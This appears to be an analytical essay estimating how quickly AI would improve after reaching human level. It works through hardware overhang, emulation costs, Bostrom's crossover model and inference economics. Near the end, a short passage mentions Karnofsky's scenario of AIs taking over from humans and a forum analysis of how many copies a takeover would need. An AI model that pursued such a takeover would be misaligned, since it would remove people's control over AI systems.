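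Amdahl's law lets one formula cover both forecasts. Suppose the first doubling after parity takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's forecast, and a share p of the work in each doubling speeds up with the AI, while the rest always takes the same calendar time. Then n doublings take 2(1 − p)n + 4p(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. Setting p = 1 gives Yudkowsky's series. With p = 0, every doubling takes two years however fast the AI is, so growth follows the calendar, as it does in Kurzweil's forecast. The table gives the years from parity to three levels of speed.

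| Share of work that speeds up | 4 times human speed | About 1,000 times | About a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Yudkowsky's series) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| 0% (calendar trend) | 4.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Growth becomes infinite only in the top row. If even a tenth of the work takes calendar time, growth levels off at one doubling every ten weeks, which is extremely fast but steady.

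The column for four times human speed hardly changes. On hardware growth alone, an AI goes from parity to four times human speed in three to four years, whichever forecaster is right. With Kurzweil's newer doubling time of sixteen months, the range is 2 to 2.7 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil expects, AI would be working four times as fast as people by about 2032. Whether doublings are measured in research time or calendar time mainly affects growth beyond that speed.

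Kurzweil's 2005 figures do not really fit the bottom row. Starting from a doubling time of sixteen months in 2030, computing can improve a billionfold by 2045 only if about two-thirds of the work speeds up along with the machines. His forecast therefore seems to require much of the feedback that Yudkowsky accused him of ignoring.

Nobody knows the true share, and the table may overstate the advantage of fast AI. A batch of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky's series allows three months for the whole fourth doubling, including design, manufacture and installation. Better chips may also not make an AI think faster. Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the serial speed of processors had barely improved since 2004, because manufacturers were adding more processors instead. Extra processors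 speed up an AI only if it can divide its thinking among them. Otherwise, they let its owner run more copies at the old speed.

Yudkowsky also considered how the share varies between fields. Doubling the speed of every astronomer would leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time", and particle physicists would still be waiting for accelerators. In mathematics, almost everything depends on how fast people think. Most laboratories fall in between. An observatory would never leave a telescope idle so that its staff could sleep, but most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers limit them more than equipment does.

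Yudkowsky expected money to move to whatever was slowest. People have had little reason to build laboratory robots that work faster than their users, but fast AI would give them one. New instruments still take longer to build than new software takes to write. He compared this delay to the delayed neutrons that kept the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, under control. About 0.6 per cent of the reactor's neutrons emerged late, and because the chain reaction depended on them, its output doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the same reaction, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

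Yudkowsky hoped to get around slow factories through protein structure prediction, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He suggested that if thinking alone could solve that problem, molecular machines that build things atom by atom would follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, after training on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Six years later, nobody has built such machines. A far more capable AI might still build them, but predicting protein structures did not remove the delay.

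### The view from inside and outside

Hutter argued in his 2012 paper that if an entire society speeds up together, its members see no explosion. By their own clocks, chip speed still doubles every two years, and the only change they notice is that the outside world keeps slowing down. People outside, living at the old speed, would see each doubling arrive sooner than the last. Yudkowsky had made a similar remark about a society running on its own chips, whose citizens "just see the planets slow down again in the sky".

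Kurzweil is calm about 2045 partly because he expects people to merge with the machines. He writes that people will enhance their minds fast enough to adapt, so his singularity would be incomprehensible only to those who remained unenhanced.

Yudkowsky's series does not become unmanageable for those people and their governments until late. Yudkowsky put the reaction time of governments at weeks or months. Doublings first become that short three and three-quarter years after parity, when the AI is sixteen times as fast as a human and the fifth doubling begins, which takes six and a half weeks. A government that acted at parity, or even when the AI was four times as fast as a human, would still have time for ordinary decisions.

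Hutter's insiders would stay calm only if factories and telescopes sped up as much as minds did. If only the AI speeds up, everything else seems slow to it. For an AI running at 1,000 times human speed, a batch of chips that takes three months to make arrives after 250 years of working time. Improvements that need no new chips become very attractive by comparison.

By 2013 that consideration had changed Yudkowsky's forecast. He no longer thought faster hardware was likely to be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion, and expected better algorithms to matter more. He also thought an AI would prefer to spread onto existing chips, and would wait for new chip factories only after it had run out of other ways to improve. If so, the gap after parity depends more on how much hardware already exists than on how quickly hardware improves.

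## How much hardware exists when the first human-level machine arrives

How much hardware exists when AI first reaches human level depends on what had delayed it. Whole brain emulation is the easiest case to reason about. It means scanning a person's brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the program thinks as the person did. A working emulation has human ability by definition, so only its speed, its price and the number of copies can vary.

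An emulation needs a scanner that can record an entire brain, models of how brain cells behave, and enough computing power to run those models. If computing power matures last, the first emulation will be slow and expensive, because it will appear as soon as somebody can barely afford one. If cell models mature last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, so the first emulation may be fast or come in thousands of copies. The economist Robin Hanson considers this order more disruptive. A late scanner would leave the same surplus of computing power, but outsiders could follow its progress as scanners handled larger pieces of brain, whereas they couldn't predict when someone would work out how neurons behave.

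Such an insight could suddenly have a large effect, because an emulation that is almost right may be useless. In an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Yudkowsky suggested, and Hanson agreed, that there is a "very sharp threshold" in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves.

### An hour of thought for $3 million

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, with guest posts from the economist James Miller and from Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. In Miller's scenario, the first emulation arrives when computing power is barely sufficient. A group with $300 million rents off-peak computers as soon as that sum is enough to prove that it has an emulation. Miller estimated that the money would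 pay for about a thousand hours on roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking.

On those figures, running the emulation for an hour costs $300,000 and yields six minutes of human thought, so an hour of human thought costs $3 million. If a human researcher costs $100 an hour, the price has to fall 30,000-fold before the emulation is worth employing. That would take about fifteen doublings of computing per dollar, or thirty years if each doubling takes two years. Miller expected that long before then, once everybody could see that cheap emulations were coming, governments would spend trillions on getting them first.

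Better emulation software would shorten the wait. Hanson expected developers to cut the computation needed by "several orders of magnitude" fairly easily, by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Further savings would then be hard to find. If software reduced the computation a thousandfold, hardware would only need to improve thirtyfold, which takes about ten years.

Suppose the hardware is ready on Miller's date but the cell models arrive thirty years later. The first emulation then costs $100 an hour, without any savings from software, so it matches humans in both ability and cost on the day it arrives.

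### Hanson and Shulman on what cheap emulations would do

Hanson and Shulman both thought the important threshold was when an emulation costs less than the people it replaces. Hanson thought an emulation that costs more than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, would be "of little direct value". Shulman thought the turning point would come when a project could run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than the cost of hiring another. From then on, hardware rather than the supply of experts would limit the project's research.

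They disagreed about what happens next. Hanson expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept emulations. Fast emulations would then work on better emulations and better chips, and the whole economy would speed up. But he expected the growth rate to jump once and then "settle into a new faster growth rate", as it did after farming and industry. People would make the easy improvements first, and the rest would be very hard.

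Extrapolating from earlier transitions, Hanson suggested that the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly is about four thousand times larger after a year, so ordinary people would lose track of events even if growth never accelerated again.

If research gets harder as it advances, a single increase in thinking speed might produce only a one-time jump in output, rather than the lasting faster growth Hanson expects. Suppose emulations raise research effort tenfold and effort then stays at that level. Progress is ten times as fast at first and slows as the problems get harder. With the exponent of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips, progress returns to its original rate only after a 100,000-fold improvement, so the effect would be hard to distinguish from lasting faster growth. With their exponent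 of more than 3 for the American economy as a whole, progress returns to its original rate once productivity has about doubled, so the effect would be a one-time jump.

The obvious reply is that effort would not stay at ten times its old level, because the research would make emulations cheaper and the same hardware would then run more of them. Shulman put this feedback into a small model. Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years of work, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

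ds/dt = h × e(s).

More knowledge raises e, which adds researchers, who produce more knowledge. Hardware stays fixed in the short run.

Suppose 1,000 engineers needed ten years to make emulations cheaper than people, so that s is 10,000 researcher-years. With hardware for 1,000 emulations, adding another 10,000 researcher-years takes ten years if the software doesn't improve. With hardware for a million, it takes less than four days. This overstates the gain because a million researchers would duplicate a lot of work. By the rule that progress rises with the 0.75 power of effort, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 180 times as fast, so the work would take three weeks. Shulman expected a government to make room for "many millions" of copies by handing over a large share of the country's server farms.

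Shulman also wrote that positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion when the hardware base is large, while diminishing returns may use up the gains when it is small. The equation doesn't quite support this. Multiplying h by ten makes every level of s arrive in a tenth of the time but doesn't change the curve's shape. Whether growth accelerates depends on how e rises with s, and Shulman acknowledged that steady doubling would need "a very specific function". So Hanson and Shulman could both be right, if improvements get harder and harder but a project with plenty of hardware would get through the easy ones before anybody outside had reacted.

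Shulman doubted that the hard problems would take long to solve. He imagined an emulation that studied the relevant research for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as a person. The copies would do about 80 million years of work in a month, and he questioned whether they would still fail to build a superhuman AI in that time. This scenario requires enough hardware to run a billion emulations at human speed. On Miller's account of the first emulation, there would be only enough hardware to run a tenth of one at that speed.

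Yudkowsky did not count emulated people who merely think faster as an intelligence explosion, calling them "more of the same but faster". But he argued that engineers who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would have to understand it well enough to make it more intelligent too. If so, the period in which emulations vary only in speed and number would be short. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than necessary, so engineers could remove a lot of it before they needed any deep understanding.

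### Early and gradual or late and sudden

Emulations now look unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. The recent memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* found that investing in them would be worthwhile mainly if a worldwide moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature, a scenario it described as unlikely. But the reasoning about hardware for emulations also applies to AI, with software in place of cell models.

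Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument they attributed to Solomonoff, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The argument was that computing power equal to a human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and that somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that. The second step was doubtful. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk on the subject, pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, and extra researchers would do little to speed them up.

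If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level AI will need the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving no room for a second copy. Further growth will require more hardware, so at first it will be only as fast as Moore's law allows.

If software holds AI back, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough to run a human-level AI. By the time somebody finds the missing ideas, there is far more hardware than one such AI needs. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". The developers can immediately use it to run many copies of the AI or a faster version.

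The table assumes a fixed budget that buys twice as much computing power every two years. It starts on the date when the budget can first buy enough computing power to run one AI at human speed, whether or not the software exists yet.

| When the software arrives | Copies at parity | Years from parity to about 1,000 copies | Years from starting point to about 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the starting point | 1 | 20 | 20 |
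| 10 years later | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 years later | about 1,000 | 0 | 20 |

The thousand copies arrive on the same date in every row, so a software delay of up to twenty years doesn't postpone them. It only shortens the time between the first human-level AI and a large population of it. This calculation ignores any help the early copies give to chip research, but a few dozen extra researchers would make little difference to an industry that employs many thousands.

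The middle row also suggests that a ten-year overhang matters less than it sounds, because 32 copies at human speed would add only about 3 per cent to a field of 1,000 researchers. If the AI can divide its thinking among the extra processors, however, one copy could run at 32 times human speed, well past the faster-than-human threshold on its first day. An overhang provides a large number of AI researchers immediately only if the wait was much longer or the budget grew as well. If a project's hardware grew about 2.5 times a year, as total sales of AI computing power have since 2024, after ten years it could run some 9,500 copies.

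Sandberg concluded that people who expect AI software to be easy should predict an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while those who expect it to be hard should predict a late and sudden one. It seemed to him "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". This conflicts with sceptics' frequent assumption that slow progress in AI means a slow transition.

But the transition could be late and gradual for at least two reasons. Human-level AI might need far more hardware than people expect. An emulation that had to simulate individual molecules, for instance, might not be possible until late this century, and even then would take up the largest computer available. Hardware might also stop improving before the software is ready, in which case a longer wait would not add to the surplus. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion holds only if hardware becomes sufficient early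 and then keeps getting cheaper.

Sandberg worried most about the late case, because it would give society almost no time to prepare and would reward whoever moved first. One remedy would be to slow Moore's law deliberately, though Sandberg doubted that anyone would want to. Another would be to work harder on brain scanning, in the hope of getting emulations while computing power was still scarce. That might fail too, because if scanners were ready but neuroscience stalled, computers would keep improving and emulations would also arrive with an overhang.

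### An AI that arrives for its first day of work

Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that the explosion would start with human-level AI, when a "sufficiently well qualified" AI "turns up for work" at a laboratory that develops AI. The AI would have to understand its own design and compete with the best human minds, so one that could only run a household would not count.

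They also had a modest explosion in mind, a climb from 1H (human-level intelligence) to 100H or 1,000H. If all the gain were in speed, an AI at 1,000H could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Even a climb that took a century would be "an explosion of sorts", because machines would be creating more capable machines. This loose definition makes it much easier to say that an explosion starts at human level.

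The estimated pace of intelligence growth depends on hardware. If the first AI runs on ordinary computers, its owners can copy it freely, and its intelligence might double in two months. If it needs an expensive supercomputer and the owners move slowly, the first doubling could take five years. Reaching 1,000H takes about ten doublings, which would take twenty months in the first case and fifty years in the second if every doubling took as long as the first.

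Loosemore and Goertzel thought a supercomputer-sized AI would "only dampen the initial stages", since falling prices and the AIs' own research would eventually remove the hardware limit. They guessed that a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. If a fixed budget bought twice as much hardware every two years, going from 300 machines to a million would take about 23 years. The AIs would shorten that, but in Solomonoff's equations machine researchers hardly affect the date of the first doubling. The "initial stages" could therefore last for many years.

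They answered several other objections by arguing that an AI could always think faster even if it could not think better. Signals between neurons take about a millisecond, and electronics could plausibly carry them a thousand times faster. This argument helps least in the supercomputer case, because an AI that already uses the best machine in the world cannot speed itself up by moving to a better one.

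Loosemore and Goertzel answered the worry that slow experiments would hold back progress by pointing out that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its staff and of its experiments at the same time. But a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and equipment until neither is much scarcer than the other, which may explain why science would reach both limits together. More researchers would probably find faster ways to run some experiments, as the paper says, but a thousand times as many researchers with the same equipment would soon have to wait to use it.

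### Deep learning

The growth of training runs fits the hardware branch better than the software branch, in which developers find a method after the hardware for it is already cheap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, some 1,600 times as many. If computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, it improved only about eightfold over those five years. Most of the rest of the increase must have come from developers buying or renting more chips and using them for longer.

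Partly finished AI is also useful, unlike a partly finished emulation. Companies earn money from systems well below human level and spend it on chips, so hardware does not pile up unused until someone has the missing insight. But developers keep finding better training methods, so the first AI to reach human level may need much less than the largest available cluster to train. In that case, there would be some hardware overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described.

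Deep learning differs from both branches because training a modern model takes far more computing power than running it. Shulman and Sandberg expected an AI developed at the limit of its makers' hardware to leave no room for a second copy, but the cluster that trained the first human-level AI could run many copies as soon as training ended. Chips that serve older models could also switch to the new one. Developers might therefore be short of hardware until they reach human-level AI and have plenty soon afterward.

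## Bostrom's crossover point and the argument that compute can be bought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected AI to improve quickly once it reached human level, for several reasons that included spare hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the takeoff starts when a machine roughly equals a representative adult human and ends when a machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He thought the takeoff would probably take between minutes and years, but he did not rule out decades.

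### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument starts from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so halving it doubles the improvement from a given effort. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative" because nobody had specified how to measure any of its terms.

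The optimization power applied to improving an AI comes from the AI itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first the AI contributes very little. Crossover is the point after which it contributes more than the project and the world combined. From then on, the optimization power going into the AI's next improvement grows in proportion to any gain in its ability.

Grace, in *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, used Google to show how far an organisation can be from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get noticeable feedback only if its products did most of its employees' work.

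Bostrom worked through two cases. If recalcitrance is a constant k and all the effort comes from the AI, intelligence grows exponentially, as e^(t/k). The other case has recalcitrance falling as 1/I, where I is the AI's intelligence. A constant outside effort c then gives dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom chose c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. When the AI's own effort is added, the equation becomes

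dI/dt = (c + I)I.

At crossover, I equals c. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, the AI is a thousand times as capable after 17.9 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 18 months.

### The years before crossover

Those 18 months begin at crossover, and Bostrom gave no figure for the time between parity and crossover. The same equation implies one if I stands for research effort. Suppose outsiders contribute the effort of N researchers and the AI at parity contributes the effort of one. Crossover then comes after

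18 × log₂((N + 1)/2) months.

With 1,000 outside researchers, that is thirteen and a half years. If the AI's owner buys K times as much hardware on the day of parity and runs copies of the AI on it, N/K replaces N in the formula. The table gives the time from parity to crossover.

| Outside researchers | No purchase | 50 times the hardware | 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 years | 0.9 years | already past crossover |
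| 1,000 | 13.5 years | 5.1 years | at crossover immediately |
| 10,000 | 18.4 years | 10.0 years | 3.7 years |

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of buying more hardware, since copies would duplicate some of each other's work. Even so, the gap ranges from zero to almost two decades, depending on how much hardware the owner can add.

All of this assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, treating the effort behind chip improvements as constant. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considered the assumption a misreading of history. He replied, citing the study by Bloom and colleagues, that the effort had risen 18-fold, and concluded that recalcitrance had been increasing.

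That conclusion does not follow from Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance, which is effort divided by the absolute gain in a year. While effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, so a given amount of effort added some 165,000 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the beginning. Recalcitrance therefore fell by the same factor, only a little more slowly than 1/I.

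Thorstad's other objection is better. He points out that decades of rapid growth in transistor counts did not make computers millions of times more intelligent. If ability rises much more slowly than hardware, Bostrom's curve may never turn upward. But this objection applies to making a single system more capable. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, doubling the hardware doubles the number of copies that can run, whether or not each copy becomes more intelligent.

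### Grace's ten steps

Grace reconstructed Bostrom's argument for a quick takeoff, adding assumptions that it seemed to need:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance probably falls or stays level when AI reaches human level.
3. People then put more optimization power into AI.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance stays high for a while before crossover.
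5. A high ratio before crossover either causes explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI therefore reaches crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power rises ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance does not rise much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. The AI therefore gets from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
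10. The whole passage from human level to superintelligence probably takes minutes to years.

Grace did not think the argument worked, and considered step 5 the most controversial. The table supports this doubt, since an AI that doubles in capability every 18 months is improving fast by ordinary standards but can still be more than thirteen years from crossover. A participant in the group's discussion similarly objected that a promising project would certainly attract interest and money, but that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

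### Tomasik on self-improvement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay written mostly in 2014, Tomasik asked what is so special about the point where machines can understand and modify themselves. People already understand the source code of AI systems and use it to improve them. They also have an advantage over a self-improving AI, because they are improving something much less intelligent than they are. Similarly, a company that is catching up can copy the market leader, while the leader has to invent. On this reasoning, AI should be "exploding" faster before it reaches human-level intelligence than after.

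Tomasik added that feedback of this kind is common. Computers help engineers design computers, and economic growth leads to more growth, yet neither process has become a runaway one. An exponential curve with a small growth constant can also lag behind steady human progress for a long time.

The objection counts against the idea that a new kind of process begins when an AI first edits its own code, but it has less bearing on how much research labor AI could add. Training another human researcher takes decades, whereas copying an AI takes only as long as finding a free computer. Tomasik accepted this, and thought the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them were perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. An AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as a human might be worth 10,000 engineers. But Tomasik expected the world to have far more than 10,000 AI developers by then, so even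 that AI would need copies before it outweighed them.

The strongest argument that parity is the wrong point to watch is that each improvement in an intelligence explosion has to speed up the next one, and at parity an improvement to the AI adds very little. In a field of 1,000 people, an AI at parity supplies about a thousandth of the effort, so making it 10 per cent better raises the total by a hundredth of one per cent. At crossover, where it supplies half the effort, the same improvement raises the total by 5 per cent. The AI can get from parity to crossover with the same abilities, but its owner has to get many times one person's output from it.

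### The compute-acquisition argument

The usual reply is that the owner can buy the multiple:

1. An AI that does human-level intellectual work earns money or attracts investors.
2. Money buys compute quickly.
3. Extra compute makes the AI faster or runs more copies of it.
4. Therefore AI with a large multiple of one human's output follows parity after about as long as a purchase takes.

Bostrom supplied most of the material for this argument. He wrote that in the short term, twice the funding buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies of the software. A project that rents cloud computers doesn't have to wait for delivery. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would pay for thousands of copies. Bostrom thought that buying hardware after AI reached human level might easily increase the available computing power by several orders of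 magnitude.

If the premises are true, Solomonoff's ten-year gap is far too long, because an owner who had just publicly demonstrated a working machine scientist would not have a small budget. This is a serious objection to expecting a long delay after parity.

The argument that compute can be bought doesn't show that human-level AI causes an explosion by itself. It explains how to get from one human-level AI to many, or to a much faster one, and that step would be unnecessary if one were enough. Someone who thinks an explosion requires faster-than-human AI can accept every premise and conclude only that such AI will come soon after human-level AI.

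### Money already spent

Whether an AI can pay for its own expansion depends on the cost of the machine it runs on. Greenblatt and Lifland's human-speed researcher needed a fifth of an H100, which is about $6,000 worth of hardware if the chip costs $30,000. If that AI earned $200,000 a year, it could buy the hardware for a second copy in eleven days, ignoring electricity. An AI with the same income that needed a billion-dollar supercomputer would take 5,000 years. Participants in Grace's reading group noted that earnings might transform a project of "9 men in a basement" but would make little difference to one with the budget of the Manhattan Project.

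Investors can spend more on hardware than one AI can earn. Bostrom expected them to invest heavily if human-level AI took the world by surprise, making a small research project the object of a worldwide effort. Tomasik thought funding might multiply by ten, or perhaps by fifty in an arms race like the Cold War. He thought even fifty times the hardware "isn't obviously that important", because the world would have fifty human-level AIs instead of one. Fifty AIs would add 5 per cent to a field of 1,000 researchers.

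Tomasik also expected investment to surge well before AI reached human level, since companies and armies would not ignore an AI that was almost as capable as a human. Grace had the same doubt about hardware. If extra machines are cheap and useful, a project should already be using a lot of them by the time its AI reaches human level. Bostrom had imagined an AI that reaches human level and then absorbs the Library of Congress in a few weeks, and Grace also asked why it would not have read most of the internet before then.

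Events have supported Grace and Tomasik. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet when the models could barely hold a conversation, and buyers of AI chips raised their spending sixteenfold without waiting for AI to match humans. One can still imagine a method that fails completely until it suddenly works, leaving investors no reason to pay earlier. But a participant in the reading group pointed out that the sudden success would then need explaining, and the ability to buy hardware doesn't explain it.

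It is also unclear how much extra funding speeds up research. Grace looked briefly at one case, renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, and found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and measures of technical progress. The comparison is loose, because a project with human-level AI would be buying researchers directly, without having to recruit and train them. Tomasik suspected that 10 to 50 times the funding would make AI research at least 10 times as fast.

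### Copies from the training cluster

Grace's objection assumes that hardware bought before parity is busy, but the training cluster is free to run copies once training ends. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated how many. He assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

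The computing power that trained the AI could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money and pay for more hardware, which could bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky drew his inputs from *Biological anchors*, a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needed for AI that could transform the world. His figure for training was about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and his figure for running the AI was about a tenth of its central estimate. Using both central estimates gives 10²⁹ / 10¹⁵, which is enough to run about three million copies for a year.

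The same division can be done for Grok 4, an existing model. Its training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year at Karnofsky's figure for compute per copy, or 16,000 at ten times that figure. Grok 4 is not a human-level researcher, and a model that was might need more compute to run. But even 16,000 copies would be sixteen times the field of 1,000 researchers.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave a similar picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could then run millions of instances of it, a number that matched the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world might hold it back.

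If that is right, the owner of the first human-level AI doesn't need to buy the compute for the multiple, because it already has the chips it bought to train the AI. This makes the gap after parity even shorter than the argument that compute can be bought suggests. It also makes parity a smaller change, because the model released six months earlier would have run in similar numbers on similar chips. Millions of AIs slightly worse than a human researcher might already be doing much of the research.

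The number of copies needed depends on whether the concern is a takeover or an intelligence explosion. Karnofsky was writing about AIs taking over from humans, and according to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, a takeover is plausible without such large numbers. An intelligence explosion requires more copies, because the AIs have to contribute more than human researchers do.

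The owner would also have other uses for the hardware. In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman pointed out that a developer can use compute to train a larger AI instead of running more copies of the existing one. A developer that started its next big training run immediately would have fewer chips left to run its new AI researchers. Serving customers would also take some of the chips.

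### Why extra chips add copies more easily than speed

The owner of a human-level AI can speed it up by moving it to a faster computer, unless it already runs on the fastest hardware in existence. In that case, the owner can only add more chips of the same kind. Because of how language models work, those chips are much better at running more copies of the AI than at speeding up a single copy.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model with 7 billion weights on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The weights fill 14 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so each token takes about 7 milliseconds and one copy can write at most about 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units could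 handle more than 10,000 tokens a second, so they are idle nearly all the time while the chip reads the weights.

Operators use this idle time by batching, which means reading the weights once and applying them to many separate streams of text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, wrote the time per token on one chip as the larger of two quantities:

pN/B and 2Nb/C.

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the rate at which the chip reads memory, b is the number of streams, and C is the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The left side is the time spent reading the weights, which doesn't depend on the number of streams. Adding a stream therefore doesn't slow the others until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at about 150 streams in the A100 example. The chip can run about 150 copies at 145 tokens a second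 each, but it can't run one copy 150 times as fast.

The real trade-off is less favourable, because each stream also needs memory for its own text. *RoofLang* (2026) modelled a range of language models, chips and cluster sizes, and found in every case that higher total output came with lower speed for each user.

Splitting one copy across several chips does make it faster, since each chip reads only part of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and those exchanges take longer as their number grows. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token on G chips is

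2 × (layers) × (exchanges per layer) × (delay per hop) × (√G − 1) + pN/(GB).

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, running on H100 chips. It uses Erdil's values of four exchanges per layer and a microsecond per hop. The model needs at least two chips to fit in memory at 16 bits per weight.

| Chips running one copy | Tokens per second |
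|---|---|
| 2 | 47 |
| 8 | 156 |
| 26 | 236 |
| 100 | 162 |

Going from two chips to 26 makes the copy five times as fast, but going on to 100 slows it down. A better network layout would help at that size, so the slowdown isn't inevitable, but there is still a limit. Erdil found that the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips in 2024 ran this model at about 150 tokens a second. He also calculated that running as fast as possible costs about three times the cheapest price per token. Speed is therefore fairly affordable up to the limit, but beyond it more chips of the same kind don't help.

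Better chips help less than their specifications suggest. In Erdil's formula, doubling the rate at which chips read memory raises the top speed by only about a quarter, because the delays between chips remain. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) likewise recommends improving memory and the delay between chips rather than arithmetic. Even a single chip may not reach its peak memory speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights writing one stream of text. An H100 reached only 27 per cent of its peak memory speed, while the much slower L4 reached 81 per cent. The study traced the H100's shortfall to delays in the processor that sends it instructions, which better software might reduce.

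One way around the limit is speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) describes this as a way to both use idle arithmetic capacity and speed up each stream. Another way is to use chips that keep the weights in very fast memory next to the processors, which some companies make. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says these chips are appealing because even the best chip with conventional high-bandwidth memory cannot give one user more than a few tens of tokens a second from a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. An owner who wanted a much faster AI would have to buy special chips, or wait for somebody to design them.

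The limit on speed matters less because language models are already fast. People speak at around three tokens a second, so a model writing 150 is about fifty times as fast as speech. Its advantage in finished work is smaller, because thinking differs from talking and reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. But if a language model is the first AI to match a human researcher, it will probably already be several times as fast as the researcher, and extra hardware would then mostly be used to run more copies.

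### How fast a developer can add compute in 2026

In Bostrom's account, a project can at first rent or buy existing machines. As AIs take up more of the world's computers, the price of computers rises, and in a competitive market it keeps rising until running another copy of an AI costs about as much as that copy earns. Later, high prices lead manufacturers to build more factories. Bostrom also noted that the first human-level AI might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, "which cannot be cheaply scaled".

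The leading developers of 2026 are large projects of that kind. A company that already uses a tenth of the world's AI chips could expand its supply at most tenfold by taking over all the rest, and would have to outbid every rival to do so. Any further growth would depend on new chip production. A developer whose stock grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with total sales of AI computing power, would need two and a half years to expand tenfold, more than four years for Tomasik's factor of fifty, and seven and a half years for a factor of a thousand.

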